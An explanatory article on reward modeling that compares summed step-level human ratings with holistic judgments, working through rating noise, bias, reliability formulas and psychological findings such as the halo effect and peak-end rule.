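# Summed step-level human ratings versus holistic judgments in reward modeling

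## Two ways to turn human judgment into a reward

A reward model is a program trained on human judgments to score an AI system's outputs. Developers build one when they can't write a formula for the quality they want, such as sound medical advice, which a doctor can usually recognise. Asking people about every output would cost far too much, so developers collect judgments on a sample, fit the reward model to them and use it to score everything else. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained game-playing programs and simulated robots this way, with people giving feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. Developers can use the scores to pick the best of several candidate outputs, or to train another model to produce outputs that score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model's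 mistakes affect the result in both cases.

A holistic judgment is one rating of a whole output, or one choice between two whole outputs. A step rating covers one part of an output, such as a reasoning step, a sentence, or a marked span of text. Step ratings also need a combination rule to turn them into one score, and the simplest rule is to add them up.

### Learning from choices between whole outputs

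Xiao and Zhu (2025) describe the usual way to build a reward model in *Foundations of Large Language Models*. A developer takes a language model already trained on large amounts of text and adds a small layer to it. The model reads a prompt x followed by an output y, and the added layer converts its internal representation at the last position into a single number, the reward r(x, y).

Raters seldom supply such numbers themselves. Most often they see two outputs for the same prompt and say which is better. Christiano and colleagues chose this format because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. The link from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B:

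$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A 1-point lead gives an output a 73% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across the rated pairs. The loss is only 0.13 when the model scores the chosen output 2 points higher than the rejected one, but 2.13 when it scores it 2 points lower, in which case training pushes the scores towards the order the rater chose.

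Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A score of 5 therefore means nothing without another score to compare it with. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy inferred from comparisons, to be tested on comparisons not used to train it and on how systems behave when they use it.

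A choice between two wholes also doesn't show which part decided it. The reward model has to infer that from the pattern across many comparisons, a problem called credit assignment. Christiano and colleagues had raters compare pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. Their model assigned a reward to every moment of a clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula compared the two clips' total rewards. The model learned rewards whose totals would explain the raters' choices. The team also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, and the plain formula does not allow for this.

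### Learning from ratings of steps

With step ratings the rater does some of the credit assignment. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, asked people to label each line of a mathematical solution positive, negative or neutral. A process reward model learns to predict such labels. If y<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and p<sub>i</sub> is the model's estimate that step i is correct given the prompt and all earlier steps, then the loss for a solution of K steps is

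$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big( y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \big)$$

An outcome reward model, by comparison, learns from one label for the whole solution, usually whether the final answer is right.

A developer who wants to rank two outputs still needs one number for each. Xiao and Zhu give the simplest recipe. Divide the output y into n segments, score each segment in the light of the prompt and the full output, and add:

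$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} r(x, y, \bar{y}_k)$$

Here ȳ<sub>k</sub> is the k-th segment. The segment scores can come from a model trained on labels of +1 for an acceptable segment and −1 for an unacceptable one. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a weighted sum, with a separate reward model and weight for each kind of error. Someone also has to decide whether to divide the output at fixed lengths, sentence ends or changes of topic. This choice affects a plain sum, because splitting one acceptable sentence into two acceptable segments raises the total by one point.

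Suppose a parent asks how to bring down a child's fever. Answer A has seven sentences, six of which are correct and one of which gives ten times the right dose of medicine. Answer B has three sentences, all correct. A rater gives +1 to each correct sentence and −1 to the wrong one, so A scores 6 − 1 = 5 and B scores 3. If these sums are treated as Bradley-Terry scores, A's lead of 2 implies that people would choose A 88% of the time. A doctor who read both answers in full would probably reject A outright because of the dose.

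The rater in this example correctly marked the dangerous sentence, but six routine successes outweighed it in the sum. If the scale had allowed a penalty of more than 3 points for a dangerous error, the order would have reversed. Judging the whole answer can also miss the error. A hurried rater may find A fuller and more helpful and never check the number, whereas a rater who has to label the dose sentence at least has to look at it.

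### Three contrasts that often travel together

Research on reward models usually contrasts "process" with "outcome", but this contrast combines three separate differences. Two of them are whether the judge rates a part or the whole, and whether that judge is a person or an automatic procedure. These two can vary independently, as the table shows.

| | A person judges | An automatic procedure judges |
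|---|---|---|
| Whole output | A rater picks the better of two answers | A checker compares the final answer with an answer key |
| Parts of the output | A rater labels each step or sentence | A program continues the solution many times from each step and counts how often it ends correctly |

The remaining difference is that only step-level ratings need a rule for combining them. The same ratings can produce opposite rankings under different rules. In the fever example, the sum ranks A higher, but the mean ranks B higher (1 against 5/7). With a product or a minimum, one bad step can give the whole answer a low score.

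Current definitions mix up who or what does the judging with how much is judged at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as an automatic verifier's verdict on the final answer and a process reward as the sum of the scores for intermediate steps. Comparing the two may therefore change both the judge and the size of the unit. The best-known experiment, by Lightman and colleagues, has this problem. They took their step labels from people and most of their outcome labels from an automatic check of the final answer, and they multiplied the step scores instead of adding them. They also caution that the training sets for their two main reward models are not directly comparable. Their comparison is informative about mathematics, but it did not include people's verdicts on whole solutions, so it cannot show by itself that people judge steps better than whole solutions.

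The lower right cell of the table needs particular care because models built from it are also called process reward models. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field by whether step labels come from people, automation or a mixture, and lists far more automated and mixed projects than purely human ones. The usual automated label measures something different from a human one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use a step's score to mean the probability that the solution will eventually reach the right answer, while others use it to mean whether the step is correct. These can differ because a strong solver can recover from a wrong step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that labels made by sampling continuations deviated significantly from human labels, regardless of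 which model did the sampling or how many samples it drew. Results from models with automated labels, whether good or poor, are therefore only weak evidence about human step ratings.

### The question at equal cost

Raters with a fixed amount of time can either rate individual steps, whose ratings a stated rule then combines, or judge whole outputs. The question is which method produces a score closer to the quality we care about. Since only differences between scores matter, a natural measure of closeness is how often the score ranks the truly better of two outputs higher.

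Wu and colleagues report that annotating one question took a worker about six minutes under either method. In that time, a worker either marked the errors in a single output or compared four outputs with one another, which makes six pairs. Step ratings therefore give more detail about each output but cover fewer outputs than holistic judgments do in the same time. Whether detail or coverage is more useful depends on how accurate each judgment is.

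Cutting an output into smaller pieces also adds rating time that the number of labels does not reflect. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons of longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. With very short clips, raters needed a while to work out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, rating time grew roughly in proportion to the clip, and the team used the shortest clips for which this held. Rating text is probably similar. Someone who rates one sentence of a medical answer must first read the question and the surrounding sentences, and can then rate the neighbouring sentences quickly.

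### Noise, bias and what agreement can show

Ratings have two kinds of error: noise, which varies from rater to rater or from one occasion to the next, and bias, which pushes ratings in the same direction and does not average out over raters. A reward model fitted to many labels averages out much of the noise but reproduces the bias.

Researchers rarely have the correct ratings to compare with, so they often measure agreement instead: how often two raters give the same label. Some agreement would occur by luck, and the kappa statistic corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 traces of a baby's heart rate. Both call 6 traces abnormal and 11 normal, and they differ on the other 3, so they agree on 85%. The first obstetrician calls 30% of the traces abnormal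 and the second 45%. If each assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52%. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieve:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.69$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 20 traces, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 1.00, which is a reason to be wary of kappas from small samples.

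Kappa is especially useful for step ratings, since most steps in most outputs are fine. Two raters who each flag 5% of sentences at random will agree on about 90% of sentences, with a kappa of zero. A milder version of this effect appears in *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test of language models on Persian idioms and proverbs, in which two native speakers labelled each model's outputs as correct, incorrect or made up. They agreed on 91.5% of GPT-4.1's outputs, with a kappa of 0.84, and on 94% of Qwen3-235B's outputs, with a kappa of only 0.58. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 47% for GPT-4.1 and 86% for Qwen3-235B.

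Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs. Classical test theory, the standard framework in psychology, treats each observed score as a true score plus an error. Reliability is then the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores (*On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*). If real differences between outputs have a variance of 4 and noise adds 1, reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80.

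A "true score" can still be biased. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* defines it as the average that repeated measurement would give, which includes any bias that recurs at every measurement. Reliability can therefore rise while validity, how closely a score tracks the quality it is meant to measure, falls. Suppose that all the raters in the last example also favour long answers, and that length, which here has nothing to do with quality, adds a variance of 3. The formula counts this as true-score variance, so reliability rises from 0.80 to 7/8, or 0.88, while the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.89 to 0.71.

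Agreement between raters also doesn't show whether their labels are correct. In the full example from Vanbelle and colleagues, one of five obstetricians calls 12 of the 20 traces abnormal, while the others call between 6 and 9 abnormal. Pairs agree on 73% of traces on average, and on 88% once that obstetrician is left out. We can't tell from the labels whether that obstetrician is careless or is the only one to notice babies in distress. An automatic answer check is an extreme case, since it returns the same verdict every time but, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge, still passes solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. In the fever example, two raters who do not know the correct dose would both mark all seven sentences of answer A as sound, and would do so again the following week. The answer would score a perfect 7 despite containing a tenfold overdose.

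## How rating errors add up across steps

Summing ten step ratings also sums their errors. These errors partly cancel if some ratings are too high and others too low, but they add up if the ratings are all off in the same direction.

Suppose a rater scores each of the k steps in an output, and write the rating of step i as

$$x_i = t_i + b + e_i$$

Here t<sub>i</sub> is the true value of step i, not the average of many repeated measurements. Petersen (2024), in *Reliability*, calls this the "Platonic" true score. The bias b is the same for every step and is positive for a lenient rater. The noise e<sub>i</sub> has mean zero and variance s², and the noise in any two steps of the same output has correlation r.

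If r, the correlation between rating errors, is 0, knowing that a rater scored one step too generously doesn't help predict the error in the next. A positive r means that something shifts several of an output's ratings in the same direction, such as a good first impression (the halo effect), a bad mood, or a mistaken belief about a fact that several steps use. In mathematics, a rater who misses an error in step 3 will probably also accept the steps that rely on it.

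Adding the ratings gives the total true value, plus a bias of kb, plus the summed noise. Each of the k errors contributes s² to the variance of that noise, and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of errors contributes rs²:

$$\text{bias} = kb, \qquad \text{noise variance} = ks^2 + k(k-1)rs^2 = ks^2\big(1 + (k-1)r\big)$$

With ten steps, s = 1 and r = 0, the variance of the total is 10, so its standard deviation is 3.2 points. With r = 0.2, the variance is 28 and the standard deviation is 5.3 points. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) calls this kind of standard deviation the standard error of measurement. If errors follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of repeated scores fall within one standard error of their average. A correlation of 0.2 is weak, since the error in one step accounts for only 4% of the variance of the error in another, but it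 nearly triples the variance of the total because it applies to all 45 pairs of errors.

Dividing the total by k gives the mean rating, which has bias b and noise variance s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. As steps are added, this variance shrinks towards zero if errors are independent, but never falls below rs² if r is positive. Reducing the noise standard deviation to half that of a single rating takes 4 steps with independent errors and 16 steps with r = 0.2, and is impossible with r at 0.25 or more.

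The source of the correlation matters when one rater compares two outputs. Suppose again that k = 10, s = 1 and r = 0.2. If the correlation comes from the rater's mood, its effect is the same on both totals and cancels when we subtract them, so the difference has a standard deviation of 4.0. If the correlation comes from a separate impression of each output, nothing cancels and the standard deviation is 7.5.

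### When more steps make the total more reliable

Whether an error of 3.2 points is large depends on how much outputs differ in true value. Suppose all outputs have k steps, the true value of a step varies between outputs with variance v², and the true values of two steps in the same output have correlation q. This correlation is high when the steps in an output tend to be good or bad together, for instance because the model either understood the question or didn't. It is close to zero when errors are isolated slips, like the wrong dose in the fever answer.

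The true totals then have variance kv²(1 + (k − 1)q), by the same arithmetic as before. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences, is

$$R_k = \frac{v^2\big(1+(k-1)q\big)}{v^2\big(1+(k-1)q\big) + s^2\big(1+(k-1)r\big)}$$

When the ratings of k steps are summed, the ratio of noise variance to true variance is (s²/v²) × (1 + (k − 1)r)/(1 + (k − 1)q). Here s² is the variance of the rating error on each step, v² is the variance of each step's true quality, r is the correlation between the errors on any two steps, and q is the correlation between their true qualities. As k grows, the ratio falls if q is larger than r, rises if q is smaller, and stays the same if they are equal. Adding steps therefore raises reliability only if true step qualities correlate more strongly than rating errors do.

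The table gives the results for ten steps when v² and s² are both 1. The last column shows the chance that the totals put two randomly chosen outputs in the right order. For normally distributed scores, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π.

| Correlation of true qualities (q) | Correlation of errors (r) | True variance | Noise variance | Reliability | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
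| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 37 | 10 | 0.79 | 85% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 37 | 37 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 10 | 37 | 0.21 | 65% |

A single step rating also has a reliability of 0.50 here, but only as a measure of that step. When the steps' true qualities don't correlate, it is a very poor guide to the other nine, so a developer who cares about the whole output still needs ratings of all ten. Their total measures the whole output no more reliably than one rating measures its step.

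Even a modest correlation between step errors, r, limits the reliability of the summed rating. With q = 0.3 and r = 0.1, reliability is 0.66 for ten steps and can't exceed 0.75 however many steps are added. If r were 0, reliability would approach 1 as the number of steps grew.

### The Spearman-Brown formula

People who design exams have long known that longer tests are more reliable. The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for the gain in 1910. If one part of a test has reliability R<sub>1</sub>, then k such parts have reliability

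$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

Ten parts with a reliability of 0.5 each would have a combined reliability of 0.91, well above any value in the table. The formula is the special case of the model in which q = 1 and r = 0. It assumes that every part measures the same thing equally well and that the errors are uncorrelated.

Questions in a vocabulary test may come close to this, because an examiner can draw them from a large pool of similar words. *Educational Measurement* (2026) quotes the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who credited Frederic Lord's 1955 idea of "random parallel tests" with getting his field to write about sampling questions as well as people. The steps of an output make up the whole output rather than a sample from a larger pool, and the sentence about the dose can't replace the sentence about drinking water. An examiner can also add new questions, but a developer who wants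 more ratings per output can only divide the same text into smaller pieces, and neighbouring pieces probably share more of their rating errors than whole steps do.

It is also easy to get a flattering answer by putting the wrong number into the formula. A developer who does not know the true values might use the observed correlation between step ratings as R<sub>1</sub>. That correlation is

$$\frac{qv^2 + rs^2}{v^2+s^2}$$

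so shared errors raise it just as shared quality does. In the third row of the table it is 0.3, from which the formula gives a reliability of 0.81 when the real figure is 0.50. In the bottom row it is 0.15, and the formula gives 0.64 when the real figure is 0.21. High internal consistency among step ratings may therefore mean only that the rater formed one impression and repeated it ten times.

The Spearman-Brown formula fits better when several people rate the same step, because the true value is the same for each rating and the errors are independent unless the raters share a misconception. If one rater's reliability is 0.5, using three raters would raise it to 0.75. But the formula also applies when three people each judge the whole output, so this gain is not a reason to prefer step ratings.

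### How a small bias per step favours long outputs

Unlike noise, the bias in a sum grows in direct proportion to the number of steps. If a rater scores every step 0.3 points too high, a 10-step output gains 3 points and a 14-step output gains 4.2, which gives the longer output an unearned lead of 1.2. If that lead is treated as a difference in Bradley-Terry scores, it implies that people would choose the longer output 77% of the time, even if the two were equally good. A rater who scores every step 0.3 points too low gives the shorter output the same advantage.

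This bias is hard to see in a single comparison. With s = 1 and independent errors, the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of 4.9 points, four times the lead the bias creates. But a reward model fitted to thousands of ratings will still learn the bias.

If raters score every step 0.3 too high, summing the ratings favors outputs with more steps. Comparisons between outputs with the same number of steps are unaffected, because both totals are too high by the same amount. For other comparisons, a developer can mix in some steps of known value, measure how far raters overshoot on them on average, and subtract that amount from every rating. This works only if the bias is the same for all steps. Ratings from someone who is lenient about vague sentences and strict about precise ones need a more complicated correction. Taking the mean of the step ratings instead of the sum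 also removes the longer output's advantage, since both scores are then 0.3 too high, but it changes what the score rewards.

Correcting the ratings doesn't stop a plain sum from depending on length. If the average step has a true value above zero, longer outputs get higher totals even from perfect raters, as the seven-sentence fever answer did.

### How an "every step must be right" rule multiplies false alarms

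For a proof or a calculation, it seems sensible to accept an output only if the rater finds no fault in any step. Suppose a rater wrongly flags a sound step with probability f, independently for each step. A completely sound output with k steps then passes with probability (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>. At f = 2%, the rule rejects 18% of sound outputs with 10 steps, 33% with 20 steps and 64% with 50 steps, so it favours shorter outputs. To wrongly reject only 5% of sound 20-step outputs, f would have to be about 0.26%.

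This mistake affects a sum much less. With labels of +1 and −1, one false alarm lowers the score of a sound 20-step output from 20 to 18. But a real error also lowers the sum by only 2 points, which is the problem with the fever answer.

Correlated errors also have the opposite effect under this rule. If a rater's false alarms all fall in the same few outputs, perhaps because the rater dislikes a particular style of proof, far fewer sound outputs contain one. In the extreme case where the rater flags every step of 2% of the outputs and no sound step elsewhere, the rule wrongly rejects only 2%.

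A developer could also require two raters to flag the same step. If their false alarms are independent, the false-alarm rate per step falls to 0.04%, and the rule rejects only 0.8% of sound 20-step outputs. However, the rule also misses more real errors. If each rater independently catches 80% of errors, both will catch the same error only 64% of the time.

### When the sum beats a holistic judgment

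Comparing summed step ratings with a holistic rating requires a common scale and a common measure of error. Suppose an output has true quality Q, and the holistic rating, converted to the scale of the summed step ratings, has bias B and noise variance S². Its mean squared error, the average squared distance between the rating and Q, is then B² + S².

The sum has an extra source of error, because the true step values may not add up to Q. A good essay can consist of ordinary sentences in an excellent order. Let the gap between the total of the true step values and Q average m, with variance g², and suppose it is unrelated to the noise. Finally, suppose that in the time it takes to rate the steps, c people could each have judged the whole output, with independent noise. The sum has the smaller mean squared error if

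$$(kb+m)^2 + g^2 + ks^2\big(1+(k-1)r\big) \;<\; B^2 + \frac{S^2}{c}$$

A numerical example shows how easily the more accurate method can change. With ten steps, s = 1 and r = 0.2, the noise variance of the sum is 28. A holistic rating with a standard deviation of 7 points has a variance of 49, so the sum is more accurate if there are no biases and no gap. If rating the steps takes as long as two holistic judgments, the average of those two has a variance of 24.5, and holistic judgment is more accurate. If the holistic raters also share a bias of 3 points, their mean squared error rises to 33.5, and the sum is again more accurate. Adding a bias of 0.3 per step raises the sum's mean squared error to 37, which makes it less accurate than holistic judgment.

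With no biases, no gap and equal rating time, the condition reduces to S > s√(k(1 + (k − 1)r)). For ten steps, the holistic rating must be more than 3.2 times as noisy as one step rating when errors are independent, and more than 5.3 times as noisy when r = 0.2. The holistic rating can easily be this noisy because it has to cover a range ten times as wide. If people rate steps and whole outputs on the same 1-to-7 scale with the same noise, multiplying the holistic rating by ten to match the total also multiplies its noise by ten. That is well above both thresholds, so the sum is more accurate.

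The weak point of this argument is the assumption of equal noise. Someone who judges a whole output has read all ten steps and may mentally average ten impressions, which would cancel much of the noise before they give a rating. How well people do this is an empirical question.

If each step's rating has a constant bias b, the summed rating of a k-step output has a bias of kb. This bias cancels when ranking outputs with the same number of steps, so only the variance of the errors can distort the ranking, but a difference in kb remains when the outputs have different numbers of steps.

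To use the condition, a developer has to measure several things:

- the noise s in step ratings and the correlation r between their errors, by having several people rate the same steps and, ideally, rate them again later;
- the noise S in holistic ratings, in the same way;
- the biases b and B, by comparing ratings with reference values that the developer has good reason to trust, such as thoroughly checked solutions;
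- the gap between the steps and the whole (m and g), which needs reference values for both;
- the time each method takes, which gives c.

Comparing raters with one another can't reveal b or B. It also understates r when every rater gets the same false impression, for example from an output's confident tone.

### What decision analysts found

Decision analysts, who help people make complicated choices, worked on the same problem in the 1980s. They often split a judgment into parts and recombine the answers with a formula, a procedure they call decomposition. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, studied it for estimates of probability. To estimate the chance that a new drug sells well, for example, an expert could first estimate the chance that a rival drug wins approval, and then the chance of good sales with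 and without the rival. The formula is

$$P(A) = \sum_i P(A \mid B_i)\,P(B_i)$$

where A is the event of interest and the B<sub>i</sub> are the possible background events. Cho (1992), in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, describes how Ravinder and colleagues treated each estimate as a true score plus a random error and allowed the errors to correlate. Write p<sub>i</sub> for the true value of P(B<sub>i</sub>) and a<sub>i</sub> for the true value of P(A | B<sub>i</sub>). Let C<sub>ij</sub> be the covariance of the errors in the p's and D<sub>ij</sub> the covariance of the errors in the a's. If errors in the p's are unrelated to errors in the a's, the variance of the final estimate is

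$$\sum_i \sum_j \big(a_i a_j C_{ij} + p_i p_j D_{ij} + C_{ij} D_{ij}\big)$$

Suppose the rival's chance of approval is 50%, and the drug's chance of selling well is 40% with the rival and 80% without it. Each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The errors in the probabilities that the rival is and isn't approved are exact opposites, because the two probabilities must add to 1. If the errors in the two sales estimates are independent, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 8.2 points, compared with 10 for a direct estimate as noisy as each component. If those errors correlate at 0.5, perhaps because the expert is optimistic about the drug in general, the standard deviation rises to 9.6 and most of the benefit is lost.

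Cho reports that Ravinder and colleagues concluded that decomposition can reduce error considerably, especially when people can assess the components more precisely than the target. They also found that adding components helps only up to a point. *Decomposition and the control of errors in decision analytic models* (Kleinmuntz, working paper 1988, book chapter 1990) generalised the framework. According to Cho, it applies to almost any score that is a weighted average, and Kleinmuntz considered such formulas particularly useful for controlling random error. Weighted step ratings have this form, with weights in place of the p's and ratings in place of the a's.

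Cho also describes a 1985 analysis by J. Scott Armstrong, which concluded that splitting an estimate improves it when the segments are fairly independent and about equally important, and the information on each is valid and reliable. In the model above, independence matters for the errors, while correlation between the true qualities helps.

Cho makes the favourable assumption that rating one attribute of an option, such as a job's pay, is as noisy as rating the whole option on the same scale. If the errors are independent and the weights are fixed and equal, using N attributes divides the standard deviation of the error by √N. Going from one attribute to two reduces it by 29%, and going from four to five reduces it by about 10%. These reductions are a best case because correlated errors would make them smaller.

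Cho also ran an experiment in which people rated six hypothetical jobs twice, two weeks apart, at four levels of detail, from a single overall rating to twelve specific attributes. With more attributes, people's scores for the same job changed significantly less between sessions. But the correlation between sessions, which reflects whether the jobs kept their relative positions, did not change significantly. The reliability formula may explain this. Averaging over attributes shrinks both the noise and the real differences between jobs, and if both shrink by the same factor, the ranking is no more reliable. Because a reward model needs a reliable ranking, less scatter in individual scores is weak evidence that step ratings help.

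Decomposing judgments reduced noise in other experiments. In *Random error in holistic evaluations and additive decompositions* (1992), weighted sums contained significantly less random error than holistic evaluations in both groups of participants, but the number of attributes made no significant difference. Correlated errors would produce roughly this result, because most of the gain then comes from the first few parts. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions in two experiments, and their decomposed probability estimates were both more reliable and more accurate than their direct ones. But these were single probabilities, whose parts can be combined with a correct formula, and no such formula is available for the quality of an essay.

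### Noisy weights and wrong weights

If people judge the weights in a weighted sum afresh each time, the weights add noise. Cho calculates that in the worst case, splitting an option into two attributes with judged weights makes the standard deviation 22% larger than that of a holistic rating. Cho considers this case unlikely because it requires one attribute to have all the weight.

Fixed weights add no noise, but they can be consistently wrong. People tend to give too much weight to whatever the analyst has described in detail. Cho cites a 1983 study by Martin Weber in which people weighted the attributes of cars. When cost per mile was split into depreciation and yearly operating costs, the two together received significantly more weight than cost per mile did as a single attribute. A plain sum of step ratings has a similar bias built in, because an idea spread over three sentences counts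 three times.

How much weighting steps incorrectly matters depends on q, the correlation between true step qualities. Suppose one step in a ten-step output matters ten times as much as each of the others, but a developer weights all ten equally. Even with perfect ratings, if step qualities are uncorrelated, the equal-weight sum has a correlation of only 0.58 with true quality and puts 70% of output pairs in the right order. If step qualities correlate at 0.3, these figures rise to 0.85 and 82%, because an output that does well on the nine minor steps usually does well on the important one too.

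This helps explain why crude weights often work. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* reviews various situations in which formulas outperformed human judges even though their weights were random except for having the right sign. Crude weights suit the fever answer poorly, because good ratings for its six correct sentences are little evidence that the dose is right.

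## How people judge a whole output

A doctor who reads a whole answer about fever can let one wrong dose outweigh six good sentences, which a sum with equal weights doesn't allow. The same freedom lets features unrelated to quality, such as a confident tone, influence the verdict. Psychologists have found several ways in which overall judgments differ from the sum of the parts. Some of these differences are mistakes, and others are the reason for wanting an overall judgment.

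### When the sum is wrong and the rater is right

A rater who judged a whole output by adding up separate ratings of its steps would get some cases wrong. One false step can invalidate a proof, no matter how many other steps are correct. A correct sentence adds nothing if it repeats an earlier one, and two pieces of advice that are each sensible can be dangerous together.

A departure is a bias if it comes from something that doesn't affect quality. Experimenters can test for this by changing only that thing, such as the supposed author of an essay, and seeing whether the ratings change. They can also show people two options side by side and see whether people stand by the ratings they gave each option on its own. Neither test requires knowing the options' true quality.

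### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), after studying how army officers rated their men. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports some of his figures. One judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with the ratings for leadership, 0.51 for physique and 0.64 for character. Thorndike thought correlations like these were too high to reflect real differences between the men.

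Correlations alone can't prove that an overall impression changes how people rate individual traits. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect* that people with pleasant personalities might really be better looking on average. They therefore ran an experiment in which a man's traits stayed the same and only the overall impression he made changed.

In the experiment, 118 students watched a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and cold and distrustful of his students in the other. Students' liking for him averaged 5.48 on an eight-point scale for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his physical appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. About half of those who saw the warm version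 liked his accent, but hardly anyone who saw the cold version did. To check that he hadn't smiled more in the warm version, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to another 34 students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between versions.

The students didn't notice the effect. Most of those who answered a question about it said that their liking for the instructor had not influenced their other ratings. Students who had seen the cold version even said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, when their dislike had actually lowered their ratings of those traits. Asking raters to explain their choices is therefore a poor way to detect a halo effect.

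Nisbett and Wilson showed that an overall impression distorts ratings of parts. This halo effect, often cited as a weakness of overall judgment, therefore produces correlated errors in step ratings. Holistic ratings are more at risk when one conspicuous trait affects the impression of the whole. Landy and Sigall tested this with writing in *Beauty Is Talent* (1974). They had 60 male students rate an essay on a nine-point scale and showed some of them a photograph of the supposed author. A well-written essay averaged 6.7 with a photograph of an attractive woman and 5.9 with one of an unattractive woman. For a badly written essay, the averages were 5.2 and 2.7.

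### Peaks, endings and duration

In *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman et al. (1993) had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt. When choosing which trial to repeat, 22 people picked the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Participants also called it less painful overall, according to Mind Hacks' *Why you might prefer more pain* (2013), and some thought it had taken less time.

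Kahneman and others explained such results with the peak-end rule. It holds that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore its length, a tendency psychologists call duration neglect. Kahneman et al. describe a study of film clips in which some versions were three times as long as others. A weighted average of the peak and final ratings predicted viewers' overall evaluations well, and duration did not improve the prediction.

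Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the rule on 682 patients having a bowel examination. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument at rest for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than the earlier part of the examination. These patients reported less pain than the others in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and later rated their total discomfort lower (4.4 against 4.9). The difference is real but small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

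The correlations in the same trial support duration neglect more strongly than they support the peak-end rule. Duration correlated only 0.10 with the later rating, even though longer examinations generally involved more total pain. But average pain predicted the rating better (0.56) than peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) did, and pain in the first minutes predicted it about as well (0.32) as pain in the last. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from many studies and reached a similar conclusion. Peak and end together correlated with overall evaluations (0.58) about as strongly as the plain average did, and duration had almost no effect. If people judged text the same way, their overall judgments would resemble the mean of the step ratings more than the sum.

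In all of these studies, people judged from memory how an experience had felt. A rater can reread an answer and doesn't have to judge it by how reading it felt. The last line of a mathematical solution may also deserve extra weight because it contains the result. Peak-end weighting is therefore only a hypothesis about how people judge text, and duration neglect is a doubtful one because raters often prefer longer answers.

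### Averaging where adding is right

Better evidence that people average comes from experiments on goods, where the correct rule is often obvious. In *Less Is Better*, Christopher Hsee (1998) asked people how much they would pay for a set of dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 pieces plus 7 more intact ones and 9 broken ones. People who saw only one set offered an average of $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger. People who saw both offered $30 for the smaller and $32 for the larger.

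The larger set can't be worth less, since the buyer could throw the broken pieces away. The separate valuations were therefore mistaken, and comparing the sets side by side removed the mistake. This is an argument for having raters choose between two outputs instead of scoring each one alone.

In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) found that sellers don't expect buyers to judge a package by the average quality of its items. In one experiment, 92% of people in the role of seller chose to add a free song download to a music player and its cover. But buyers offered an average of about $177 for the package with the download and $242 without it. The cheap extra apparently made the whole package seem less valuable by lowering the average quality of its items.

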